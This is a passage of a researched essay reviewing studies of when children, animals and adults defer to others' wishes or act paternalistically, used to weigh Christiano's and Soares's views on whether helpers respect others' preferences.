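Knowing what someone wants doesn't make giving it to her easy. In *Mine or Yours?*, Brownell, Iesue and colleagues watched 51 children aged 18 and 24 months play with an adult who had no toys or food of her own. The adult gave increasingly explicit cues about what she wanted. The 24-month-olds shared often and without much prompting. The 18-month-olds shared too, but they needed several opportunities and more explicit cues.

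Choosing a present is harder, because the child has to think about someone else's wishes while having her own. Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010), in *Preschoolers’ understanding of others’ desires*, asked children to pick a gift for their mothers, who wanted something different from what the children wanted. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds. In a second experiment, children who were first given what they wanted for themselves chose a suitable gift significantly more often than children whose own wishes were unsatisfied. Expecting to get what they wanted also helped.

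Getting their own present wouldn't have taught the three-year-olds in that experiment to work out what their mothers wanted, so they must already have had that ability. Their own desires seem to have got in the way. Proft and colleagues also found that three-year-olds who could say what people wanted had trouble acting on it in a competitive game. Part of what children develop between three and five is therefore the ability to set their own wishes aside, which a helper with no wishes for itself would not need.

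*What will you want tomorrow?* reports that children, unlike adults, also mispredict what another person will want in the future.

### Handing over the cup that isn't broken

Children sometimes help by refusing to do what they are asked. Martin and Olson (2013), in *When kids know better*, showed three-year-olds pairs of objects in which one worked and the other didn't. Nicholson, in *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, reports that 58 children took part and that the objects included a dried-up marker and a toy phone. An adult named a task, such as pouring water or writing a note, and asked for the object that didn't work. According to the Yale Daily News, the children gave her the working one more than two thirds of the time. They happily handed over a faulty object when it suited an unusual task, according to the BPS Research Digest (2013), so they weren't simply avoiding broken things. In another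 part of the study, children warned an adult who was about to use the wrong object.

Martin and Olson call it "paternalistic helping" when a child gives a woman a sound cup instead of the cracked one she asked for. But she wants to pour water, and she asked for the cracked cup only because she hadn't noticed the crack. The child is giving her what she wants, so in the sense used here the child is deferring to her.

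In *What you really want*, Anderson and Martin (2023) found the same behaviour a year earlier. They showed 40 two-year-olds in New Zealand a tube that played music when someone dropped a block into it. Some blocks were in a clear box and others in a closed one. A woman who hadn't seen the demonstration came in, said she could see a block, and asked for "the block" so that she could play a song. When blocks from both boxes worked, 19 of 20 children gave her one she could see. When only the hidden blocks worked, 15 of 20 gave her a hidden one.

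To check whether the children just wanted to hear the music, Anderson and Martin tested another 20 children with a woman who wanted a block for her tower and could use either kind. Eleven chose a visible block and nine a hidden one, and 18 of the 20 handed the block to her instead of putting it in the tube themselves. So the two-year-olds were attending to her goal, although it is unclear why they no longer preferred the blocks she could see.

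Older children come to expect this kind of help from other people. Yang and Liberman, in *Children’s expectations of paternalistic helping*, told stories to 502 children aged 3 to 12 in which one character, Alex, asks another, Taylor, for a cup without knowing that it has a hole in it. When Alex wanted to drink water, 68% of the children expected Taylor to hand over an intact cup instead, compared with 42% when Alex only wanted somewhere to keep a ball. In a second study, where all the stories were about drinking water, 60% of the children expected a classmate to give the intact cup, but only 38% expected an enemy to. Apparently, many children expect people to give someone they dislike exactly what that person asks for, even when it won't work.

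### Chocolate that makes you sick

A child who gives someone an unbroken cup doesn't overrule any wish of theirs. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson (2016) tested whether children will also overrule a wish. They introduced 40 five-year-olds to a child on a screen, who the participants believed was in another room. The child (Benjamin, if the participant was a boy) said he wanted chocolate rather than fruit snacks. In one version, his mother then came in and reminded him that chocolate always made him very sick, and he agreed. In the other, she mentioned only that he had been sick the week before. The participants then chose which snack to send him.

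When the chocolate Benjamin wanted was harmless, 15 of 20 children sent it. When it would make him sick, only 5 of 20 did, and the other 15 sent fruit snacks. Nearly all of them remembered what he had asked for. Benjamin knew the chocolate would make him sick and still wanted it, so the children couldn't treat his request as a simple mistake, like asking for a broken cup.

In a second experiment, the alternative was carrots, and the children no longer overruled the request for chocolate, even though it would make the recipient sick. This wasn't just because the children disliked carrots, since those in a control group sent carrots to a recipient who asked for them.

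These children resemble the mixed benefactor in the gym-pass example. Suppose Benjamin's pleasure is 3 for chocolate, 2 for fruit snacks and 0 for carrots, and the helper subtracts 2 for anything that makes him sick. Chocolate makes him sick, so it scores 1, which is less than fruit snacks but more than carrots. The helper therefore refuses him chocolate only when there is something else he would quite like.

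The experiment doesn't show exactly why the children overruled him. Only 4 of the 15 who sent fruit snacks mentioned that he might get sick. Three said he had wanted the fruit snacks, though he hadn't, and most of the others gave unrelated reasons or none. The children may have taken his mother's remark as a rule against chocolate and obeyed her. Benjamin presumably also wanted not to be sick, though he never said so, and a child who acted on that wish could claim to be deferring to him. The same ambiguity came up with the patient who refuses treatment because she is afraid of the pain.

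Even so, paternalism of some kind appears by the age of five. Anderson and Martin point out that there is no evidence that younger children overrule a person's clear desire in order to benefit that person. Researchers have looked mainly at five-year-olds, partly because younger children struggle to keep in mind what someone wants, what will happen if that person gets it and what else is available. In earlier studies, younger children either mostly followed the person's wishes or chose at random.

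### Apes and jays

Comparing children with other animals can help show which abilities depend on a human mind. Kaminski and colleagues compared 71 children aged 5 to 11, from Germany, Namibia and Samoa, with 25 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Each participant watched an adult show that they liked one of two foods. The adult then chose between two covered cups while a screen blocked the participant's view, and the participant chose next. The participant could also take a third cup, which the adult couldn't reach and which held a food the participant liked moderately well. This was the safer choice if the adult and the participant had the same favourite food, because the adult had probably taken it.

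The children understood this. In Germany, they took the third cup with a probability of 80% when competing against an adult with the same tastes, and 33% against one with opposite tastes. The figures were 65% and 30% in Namibia and 60% and 18% in Samoa. The apes mostly went for their own favourite food whoever had chosen first, although in training they had readily taken the third option after seeing someone else take the favourite. They may have found their human competitor harder to understand than another ape, and the samples were small.

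The children in this game used their knowledge of the adult's tastes to get food for themselves. This shows that they could model another person's preferences, but it doesn't show that they wanted to satisfy those preferences.

Chimpanzees can be good helpers when they can see what a partner needs. In 2012, Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues gave chimpanzees seven objects while a partner in the next booth needed either a stick or a straw to get some juice. When they could see the partner's problem, they tended to pass the right tool. When a panel blocked their view, they still passed something if the partner asked, but they no longer picked the right tool. Like the two-year-olds with the blocks, they worked out which tool would serve a goal, but they didn't have to understand that the partner's tastes differed from their own.

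The best evidence that an animal can do this comes from Eurasian jays. Males feed their mates during courtship, and a jay that has just eaten a lot of one food prefers another. In 2013, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues let males watch a female eat her fill of one kind of larva, then choose which kind to give her. The males tended to give her the other kind, but only if they had seen what she had eaten, so they weren't just reacting to how she behaved. A 2014 follow-up found that a male's own appetite biased his choice towards what he wanted himself, much as in the younger infants. In 2021, the same research group reported little evidence that jays take another bird's desires into account when they hide food. Hiding food is a different behaviour from feeding a mate, but the result makes the original interpretation less secure.

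If the jays track what a mate wants, a fairly small brain can manage a narrow form of deference. That deference may extend only to one partner, a few foods and one season. A male could also succeed by following a simple rule, such as "give her something she hasn't just eaten", without any idea of what she wants.

### What can the order of appearance show?

Children seem to begin by offering what they like themselves, then learn to offer what the other person likes, and only later overrule people for their own good. This order suggests that deferring to others' preferences is harder than assuming they share one's own, but no harder than paternalism.

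This depends on how we interpret infants who give crackers to someone who likes broccoli. Doan and colleagues note that such an infant might think everyone likes crackers, or might think crackers are simply better. Both beliefs would lead to the same gift in their test. An infant who gives crackers because she thinks they are better is close to benefiting people by her own standard. On that reading, a crude form of own-standard beneficence comes before deference, and only the more considerate form, which weighs Benjamin's wish against his health, comes later.

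The order in which the two dispositions appear also depends on much besides complexity. Babies recognize faces long before they can add, although a program that adds numbers is far shorter than one that recognizes faces. Evolution has presumably given babies a head start with faces, and may have done the same with other people's wants. A child may also defer late because she hasn't seen enough disagreement, is shy of strangers, or wants the crackers for herself, none of which would add to the description length of deference.

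*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) makes a more direct comparison using memo, a programming language for writing models of what people know and think, and memo-junior, a restricted version that matches how three-year-olds reason about other people's beliefs. The statement for what someone knows takes fewer lines of code to implement than the statements for what someone thinks or observes, and memo-junior includes only the simpler statement. The paper argues that this fits the evidence that children have a coherent grasp of desire, emotion and perception before they understand false beliefs. However, the line counts depend on memo's design, and they measure what it takes to represent other people's minds, not to want them to get what they like.

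## Do adults defer when they can decide for someone else?

An adult who gives you something you don't want may have misjudged your wishes or overruled them. Only overruling shows an unwillingness to defer, so we need to tell the two apart before we can judge the reply that deference is common among humans.

Soares thought that helpers bias the outcome towards their own values, but if a daughter tries to follow her father's wishes and misjudges them, her mistake is not evidence for this. Experimenters can measure people's willingness to defer separately from how well they judge others' wishes by telling them what someone else wants and then letting them decide for that person.

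### Patches instead of money

In an experiment published in 2007, some people could donate money to a smoker with diabetes, and others could donate nicotine patches. The smoker was willing to pay something for patches, but less than the market price. Suppose he would pay $20 for patches that cost $50. He then values $50 in cash much more than the patches, so a donor who defers to his preferences should prefer to give cash.

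Average donations were 40% higher in the group that gave nicotine patches than in the group that gave money, and when people could give both, more than 90% of the donations were in patches. The experimenters found the same pattern when they replaced the money with food stamps or the patches with exercise. A donor who says that the smoker would want the patches if he thought harder about his health is making a claim about the smoker's extrapolated volition, not his actual wishes, which were different.

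Giving goods instead of money doesn't always override the recipient's preferences. Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2020), in *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments*, studied households in a large Ethiopian welfare programme that pays mostly in cash. Most recipients said they preferred some or all of their aid in food, even though food payments took more of their time, and this preference grew when food prices rose. A donor who insisted on giving these households only cash for their own good would be acting paternalistically.

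### Protecting people from impatience

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, let 303 people in Cologne limit what a later participant could choose. Each decider saw three possible payments. One set was €15 in six months; €3 now and €10 in six months; or €5 now and €1 in six months. The decider could remove one or two of these options. Deciders gained nothing by removing options, and they could send advice instead, by writing a message or marking an option they advised against.

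Deciders removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 38% of deciders never removed anything, while 45% removed options only in ways that forced the other person to be more patient. One decider who removed options explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Another, who left them all in place, wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

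Economists often defend such restrictions by saying that money available today tempts people into choices they will regret. If the deciders had been worried about temptation, they should have removed options less often when the experimenters delayed every payment by a week. They removed them about as often as before, so it seems they simply disapproved of impatience.

But the deciders did take the other person into account. In some rounds they read a short self-description, and they were stricter with people who said they were impatient and often regretted it than with people who said they were impatient and happy that way. The difference was modest, about 31 cents in the largest early payment they allowed, which averaged a little over €3.

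More patient deciders also imposed more patience on others. They may have assumed that other people shared their ideals, or overruled people whose ideals differed. They probably did both to some extent, since they wrongly expected other people's choices to resemble their own.

Deciders' interventions seem to have depended partly on having a view about what is good. In another condition, the experimenters replaced the delayed payment with a payment in an invented currency, which each recipient could convert into euros at a private rate. The choices had the same structure, but there was no virtue in preferring one currency to the other. Deciders removed options and described this as helpful in 12% of these rounds, compared with 26% when the choice involved patience.

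Brütt and Ernst (2025), in *Far from free*, ran a similar experiment with a representative sample of 600 US adults. Each participant decided once for someone who shared many of the traits they considered central to their identity, such as religion or politics, and once for someone who shared few of them. Participants removed 24% of the options overall, and 115 of them (19%) never removed any.

Participants restricted the similar and the dissimilar person about equally often. But their restrictions on the similar person more closely followed their beliefs about what that person would choose, while their restrictions on the dissimilar person more closely followed their own preferences. They were also about five percentage points less likely to think that restricting the dissimilar person was an improvement. The comparison between beliefs and preferences wasn't part of the study's original plan,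 so it needs repeating.

### Informing and forbidding

You can often help someone avoid a mistake without taking the decision away from them. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) asked more than 14,000 US adults to decide whether to intervene in another person's choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The participants knew that this person was about to gamble because of a mistake about the odds, and would have preferred the $4 knowing the true odds.

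Some participants could tell the person the true odds, and others could take away the choice and hand over the $4. Either way, the person would end up with the $4. In the first experiment, with 8,004 participants, about 87% of those who could inform the person did so, but only about 32% of those who could take away the choice did. The rates were similar whether the person had miscalculated the odds or received false information, and Republicans behaved much like other participants.

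The person with the wrong odds is like the woman who asks a three-year-old for a cracked cup because she hasn't noticed the crack. Anyone who intervenes is serving a wish the person already has, so these participants weren't imposing a different idea of what was good. They disagreed about whether serving the wish justified taking away the choice.

A second experiment, with 6,033 participants, added a group who could not let the other person choose a payment and had to pick one for them.

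| What participants could do | Share who did it |
|---|---|
| Tell the person the true odds | 82.5% |
| Give the person the $4, when they had to pick one payment or the other | 69.8% |
| Take away the person's choice and give them the $4 | 35.4% |

In the group that had to pick, 30% chose the gamble for someone they knew would prefer the $4. The gamble pays $5 on average, so they may have thought they were doing the person a favour. Participants who liked taking risks themselves were more likely to choose it, which suggests that some were applying their own standard.

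The figures also show that people can leave a choice alone for different reasons. About 65% of those who could take the choice away refused. But about 30% of people apparently thought the gamble was better anyway, so only about 34% would have considered the $4 better and still left the person free to lose it. This is an estimate because each participant faced only one of the three situations.

Similar attitudes seem to be widespread. *Paternalism Across the World* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues) surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and found a general preference for policies that influence people over policies that restrict them. The gap was larger where people were economically secure and democracy was better established. But *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World* (Bartling, 2022) describes a survey about government intervention, in which nobody decided anything for another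 person. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,902 people in ten countries and found that most valued other people's freedom of choice for its own sake. Most people outside the rich West may therefore share this attitude, but there is much less evidence about what they do when they control someone else's options.

### Giving people what they want without letting them choose

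So far, respecting someone's preferences and letting them choose have mostly gone together, but a study of food aid separates them. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,997 US adults to make decisions for someone who receives SNAP benefits (formerly food stamps). The recipient would get either a monthly box of groceries costing $55 to $75 or gift cards for other goods. Participants could impose the groceries or let the recipient choose. One recipient in 20 was real, and participants knew that if their recipient was real, the researchers would carry out one of their decisions.

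When the gift cards were worth about as much as the groceries, roughly 52% of participants imposed the groceries. About 8% never imposed them, and about 13% imposed them even when the cards were worth $130, twice the cost of the groceries.

The same participants also had to pick groceries or gift cards for the recipient, without the option of letting him choose. Here they paid close attention to what he wanted. When they learned that he valued the groceries at more than $70 in gift cards, the cards had to be worth $19 more, on average, before they would pick them for him, and when they learned that he valued the groceries at less than $70, they would pick cards worth about $14 less.

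Many participants apparently wanted the recipient to have what he preferred but did not want to let him choose it. The researchers estimate that without this reluctance, the share who imposed groceries would fall from 52% to 29%. The reluctance isn't a way of benefiting the recipient by one's own standards, because it doesn't depend on thinking that he will be better off. It wasn't spite either, since 90% of participants gave him more than half when dividing $50 between him and a random taxpayer.

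Participants didn't seem to be promoting good health, because they imposed a healthy box about as readily as an ordinary one. But they became more restrictive after reading that drinking alcohol was common among recipients and that some gift cards could buy alcohol. This fits the Cologne result that people intervened more when they disapproved of what the other person might choose.

People sometimes value giving others a choice more than the likely results would justify. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin found that 73% of participants in their experiments on health care and legal aid for poor people made choices that couldn't be explained by concern for welfare alone. In a related experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants were willing to pay to give tenants facing eviction a choice between cash and a lawyer, even if they thought the tenants would probably take the cash. But participants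 couldn't force tenants to take the lawyer, so we don't know how many would have.

### Presents, relatives and doctors

Someone who intends to give you what you want can still get it wrong, even after you have told them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting* (2011) gives the example of a husband who asks for a woodworking router for his birthday. His wife thinks good seats at a football game would impress him more, but she is probably wrong.

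*Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reports five studies of such gifts. Recipients were more appreciative of presents they had asked for than of presents they had not. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally, and overestimated how thoughtful an unrequested present would seem. A giver who buys the football tickets knows what her husband asked for but wrongly predicts how he will feel about getting something else. She may have no wish to improve his life by her own standards. Journals have retracted several other papers by Gino over concerns about their data, though she denies wrongdoing. Independent confirmation would make this finding more secure.

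The stakes are much higher when a patient can no longer speak for herself and doctors ask a relative what she would have chosen. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of how well these surrogates predict patients' choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in situations such as being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine. They then asked each surrogate to predict the patient's answers. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 situations, more than 90% of which involved treatment to save or sustain the patient's life.

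According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the surrogates in the review were right 68% of the time. They did better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on those about life with dementia (58%). A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes did not make surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median accuracy of 71%, with studies ranging from 33% to 100%.

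A surrogate may predict a patient's choices accurately without knowing the patient well. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients said they would want it, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87% of the time, while always guessing that patients would refuse the procedure would have been right 90.5% of the time. Surrogates know roughly what most people want, but in this study they showed little sign of knowing how their own relative differed from most people.

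Doctors can make large mistakes of the same kind. In *Patients' Preferences Matter*, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) call it a "silent misdiagnosis" when a doctor identifies the disease correctly but misjudges what the patient cares about, and so recommends the wrong treatment. In one example, from Dartmouth's *'Silent' Misdiagnoses by Doctors Are Common, and Come at Great Cost* (2012), doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% did. A surgeon who wanted to respect her patients' wishes and relied on the doctors' estimate would try to save the breast for many women who cared more about something else.

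Wishes can also get lost after a patient has stated them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30% of the time. Some of the mismatch may have come from doctors who disagreed with the patients, but poor communication and record-keeping could also cause it.

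### Would better information help?

If wrong guesses explain why people restrict others, correcting the guesses should reduce the restrictions. In the food-aid study, participants overestimated by more than 50% how much recipients valued the groceries. The researchers estimate that correcting these beliefs would reduce the share imposing groceries from 52% to 29%, so many participants were more restrictive than they meant to be. They estimate that removing the reluctance to grant a choice would have about as large an effect.

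The result was different in Kenya. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hickman in which people living in extreme poverty overestimated how readily their peers would spend money on alcohol and cigarettes. Correcting this belief did not make them much less willing to restrict what their peers could do, so the mistaken belief doesn't seem to have been the main reason for their paternalism.

Some surrogates also depart from a patient's wishes for reasons other than ignorance. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of educated white women in the US, in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's wellbeing than to her preferences. It also cites a review that found surrogates predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to choose as the patient would. Some errors in such studies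 may therefore come from surrogates who say what they think is best.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports similar evidence from interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that would estimate what a patient would choose. Five said they wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. The other 21 liked the idea, but a common view was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision was made, and for people who hold that view even a perfect prediction would not settle the decision.

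Deciders also respond to how much the other person knows. In two experiments reported in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), they intervened over 60% less often when the person facing the choice was fully informed about it than when that person was not. So a lot of paternalism is a response to ignorance and should disappear once people understand their options. But deciders who intervened were less likely to provide information. And when deciders knew the other person's preferences, they used them to choose which option to impose, but relied on their own preferences to a similar extent.

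### Does this favour Christiano or Soares?

Soares seems to be right that people favour what they themselves value when they help others. The donors who gave patches, the patient deciders in Cologne and the surrogates who put wellbeing first all did this. Only a minority of people in these experiments never restricted anyone, at 38% in Cologne, 19% in Brütt and Ernst's US sample and 8% in the food-aid study. The three tasks differed, so these figures don't measure how common consistent deference is in general, but they make it hard to call such deference the normal human disposition.

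Christiano's argument required only a little weight on what others want, and people in these experiments gave it considerable weight. Grossmann's deciders, for instance, drew on the other person's preferences about as much as on their own. In the earlier algebra for a mixed benefactor, if the two standards have equal weight, people lose at most one unit of what they want for each unit the benefactor gains by its own standard. That is a real loss, but such a benefactor wouldn't do something people hated for a slight improvement by its own standard.

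Christiano's picture of the ordinary helper also fits how people behave when they could easily respect a choice. In *Free to Fail?*, participants could correct someone's mistake without giving anything up, and more than 80% did. People were much more likely to override others when they disapproved of impatience or drinking. The birthday present is an exception, because the giver has already heard what her husband wants and could easily buy it.

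These experiments hardly test Christiano's most important claim, that people would stop if those they were helping objected. The later participants in Cologne ranked all three payments without knowing which ones the decider had removed, so they had no chance to complain. The patients in the surrogate studies couldn't object either, because they could no longer speak for themselves in the situations studied. We would learn more from an experiment where the other person could ask for an option back and the decider had to answer.

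Most of the choices also involved small sums of money. Soares worried about helpers who would remake a whole civilization. Someone who removes a €5 option might be horrified by that, or might be more determined to interfere because so much was at stake. Brütt and Ernst's experiment slightly supports Soares's view about creatures very different from us, since people relied more on their own preferences when deciding for someone unlike themselves. But even the least similar people it paired both lived in the United States and faced the same three sums of money.

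## Where did human respect for others' autonomy come from?

Many of the adults in these experiments respected other people's wishes and choices to some extent. If people acquired this attitude under conditions most social creatures face, other intelligent species probably have something like it. If they acquired it through accidents of human history, Christiano's single example of a kind species is much weaker evidence about other minds.

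Respecting people's autonomy includes both leaving their affairs alone and helping them in the ways they want. Biologists have a simple model of leaving others alone, which they developed to explain why animals often don't fight over territory.

### Why intruders back down

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analysed contests between two animals that want the same thing. In one version, each animal is either a "hawk", which fights until it wins or gets hurt, or a "dove", which displays but retreats if the other attacks. Let *V* be the number of offspring an animal gains by winning and *C* the number it loses by getting hurt. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or to get hurt, so each gains (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains *V* and the dove gains nothing. When two doves meet, each is equally likely to win, so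 each gains *V*/2 on average. The table shows these average gains when *V* = 2 and *C* = 4.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A lone hawk does better than the doves around it, and a lone dove does better than the hawks around it, so the population ends up mixed. If a share *P* of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages −*P* + 2(1 − *P*) = 2 − 3*P* and a dove averages 1 − *P*. These averages are equal when *P* is one half (in general, *V*/*C*), and every animal then averages 0.5.

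Now suppose the animals follow a rule of fighting if they were there first and retreating if they came second. An animal that is the owner half the time gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. That is twice what animals get in the mixed population, because nobody gets hurt. A hawk among these rule-followers also gets 2 as owner, but it gets −1 when it attacks an owner, so it averages 0.5. A dove also averages 0.5, because it shares the prize as owner and gets nothing as intruder. Neither can spread, because both average less than the rule-followers.

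The rule fails when the loss from fighting is smaller than the value of the prize. If *C* is only 1, two hawks expect 0.5 each, so an intruder does better by attacking than by retreating. A hawk among rule-followers averages 1.25 while they average 1, so hawks take over. Each hawk then averages 0.5, half of what everyone had under the rule.

Owners don't have to be stronger, or to value the territory more, for the rule to work. Maynard Smith (1989) recalls in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that researchers tried hard to show that owners do value it more, and were only sometimes right. Animals also use size to settle contests. Funnel-web spiders vibrate the web they are competing for, which reveals which of them is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it win.

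The opposite rule, under which the owner always gives way to the newcomer, is just as stable in the basic model. So we can expect animals to settle on some rule, but not necessarily on respect for owners. But owners often have more to lose, since they have explored the territory and perhaps built a nest there. In one version of the model that includes this difference, a population that began by ignoring it would evolve to let owners win.

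This is a reasonable account of how boundaries like Carlsmith's could arise. But an intruder that retreats only has to know who was there first, not what the owner wants, and it would do nothing to help a starving owner. The model also assumes that any animal may be an owner or an intruder. An intruder with no hope of a territory elsewhere has few future offspring to lose if it is injured, so it may well attack.

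### Partners who can leave

People might have become helpful because they could choose whom to live and work with. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, contrast this "partner choice" with "partner control", where you can't change partners and can only respond to bad treatment by behaving badly in return. One of their examples of partner choice is a small reef fish that cleans larger fish. It can eat its clients' parasites, which benefits both sides, or it can cheat by eating their mucus. Clients tend to leave a cleaner that cheats, and cleaners behave better when another potential client is nearby.

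Being able to leave also limits how unfair a bargain can be. A dominant partner can dictate terms to someone with nowhere else to go, who may do best to accept almost anything, but someone who could do better elsewhere will refuse. Baumard and colleagues use this to explain why people share costs and benefits fairly, but it should favour deference too, because the person being helped decides whether to stay. If the friend in the gym-pass example can keep only one of her benefactors, she will prefer the one who buys cinema tickets, however sincerely the other believes in exercise. Baumard and colleagues similarly argue that people don't look for a utilitarian partner who would sacrifice them for the good of a larger group, though some philosophers might admire him.

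Hunter-gatherers can often move away from people they don't get along with. In the ethnographies that Baumard and colleagues cite, the Hadza of Tanzania move between camps so easily that one side in a quarrel is likely to go elsewhere. An Inuit who disliked others in the band would often move his tent or igloo to the far end of the camp, or join another settlement. Among the Chenchu of India, a man usually has only two or three other groups to try, and if he is known to be difficult, he may find that none will keep him for long.

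The explanation so far shows why people would be considerate when it benefits them. Baumard and colleagues imagine choosing between Bob, who respects other people's interests when that benefits him, and Ann, who does so for its own sake. Ann is the safer partner because she is less likely to cheat when she could get away with it. Bob can imitate her, but a single mistake about who is watching could ruin his reputation, and people are good at detecting motives. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They were outraged if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy.

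Partner choice is less helpful for explaining kindness to people who have little to offer. In *From partner choice to equity*, Warneken argues that setting merit aside to help those in need is an essential part of human fairness, and that the theory does not fully explain what is special about human morality. Cleaner fish, for example, have clients who can leave, but they show no sign of morality.

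### Cooperating without looking

The administrator's hesitation looks bad because it suggests that a larger sum might have changed his mind. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) analysed this idea with a game in *Cooperate without looking*. In each round, a helper receives a sealed envelope showing how much they would gain by letting a friend down. The helper chooses whether to look inside, then either helps or lets the friend down. The friend sees both choices and can end the relationship.

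Suppose the helper gets 1 from each round of helping, and the relationship has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so helping every time is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. Letting the friend down gets the helper 2 in four rounds out of five and 12 in the other one. The friend gains 1 when the helper helps and loses 10 otherwise. If the helper lets the friend down only when doing so is worth 12, the friend loses an average of 1.2 per round (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2) and would be better off alone. The table shows the helper's expected total.

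| What the helper does | Friend leaves if the helper looks or fails to help | Friend leaves only if the helper fails to help |
|---|---|---|
| Helps without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks, then always helps | 1 | 5 |
| Looks, and helps only when the temptation is small | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Never helps | 4 | 4 |

If the friend tolerates looking, the helper does best by waiting for a big temptation and giving in to it, but if the friend leaves as soon as the helper looks, the helper does best by never looking. In general, helping without looking is stable if the relationship is worth at least as much (5 here) as the average temptation (4), while looking and always helping is stable only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the largest temptation (12). So refusing to look matters most when temptations are usually small but occasionally very large.

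Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that gradually adopt the most successful strategies. They ran 50 versions of the game, starting each from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies. Some populations settled on helping without looking. But a population in which nobody helps and everybody leaves is always stable too, so the outcome depends partly on the starting mixture.

This applies to deference if we treat the temptation as the benefactor's belief that overruling someone would do a great deal of good. Suppose Rosa wants to stay in her own house, but her carer reconsiders every morning whether she would be better off in a care home. The carer may respect her wishes for months, then one day conclude that the case for moving her is overwhelming. Rosa can more safely give her keys to a carer who regards the decision as hers and doesn't keep reopening it.

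Hoffman and colleagues apply the model to Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, though they don't discuss paternalism. They suggest that we dislike people who use others because such people will probably mistreat their own partners when it becomes convenient. They don't recommend ignoring consequences in general. They think we want politicians to consider carefully how a war would harm us, but not how opposing it would hurt their chances at the next election.

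One of their examples shows that refusing to calculate can also work against deference. Many people think dwarf-tossing violates the dwarves' dignity, even though the dwarves take part willingly for money. Banning it for that reason would overrule their choice. Similarly, someone who refuses to weigh life against anything else may deny a dying patient's request for euthanasia. The model explains why we trust people with firm commitments, but a commitment to the sanctity of life can be as firm as a commitment to respecting choices.

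The model also requires that a helper can't look without others noticing. This is plausible for humans, who can give themselves away by hesitating, blushing or asking how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it. In one study, people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who returned it after hesitating.

### Headmen over themselves

Rosa could protect herself by dismissing her carer. People who can't easily leave may instead join forces against anyone who tries to control them. Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that nomadic hunter-gatherers have long done this. He thinks that humans, like the African great apes, have an inborn tendency to form hierarchies, but that nomadic bands reverse the hierarchy so that the weak jointly dominate the strong.

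Hunter-gatherer bands usually respond mildly at first when someone tries to dominate others. The !Kung of the Kalahari may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief", and when a Hadza man tried to get others to work for him, they let him know they found his efforts funny. Bands also disobey or depose leaders, stop speaking to offenders or move camp without them. If someone threatens other people's lives or freedom and nothing milder works, the band may kill him.

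Boehm thinks these people are protecting personal autonomy. A !Kung man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that of course his people had headmen: "each of us is headman over himself." Among the Pintupi of Australia, people may assert their autonomy only in ways that don't threaten anyone else's. A 1991 survey by Peter Gardner found that foragers predictably care about their autonomy and work to preserve it. Bands treat giving orders to an equal as an offence, so good intentions presumably wouldn't excuse it.

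Boehm considers this attitude universal among foragers who live in small nomadic bands. His evidence is weaker than "universal" suggests, because there were too few useful accounts for a systematic sample and he used whatever he could find. Chiefdoms and some settled foragers, by contrast, accept hierarchy. Even in nomadic bands, the rule mainly protects the heads of households, who are usually men, and people have much more authority over others within the family. When a visiting scientist asked about chiefs among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, one man replied that the men were all captains and the women were all sailors.

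The boundaries of personal autonomy also differ from those in a modern liberal society. A hunter who brings home a large animal must share the meat, and when a band is deciding where to move, the majority may put strong pressure on the minority to agree.

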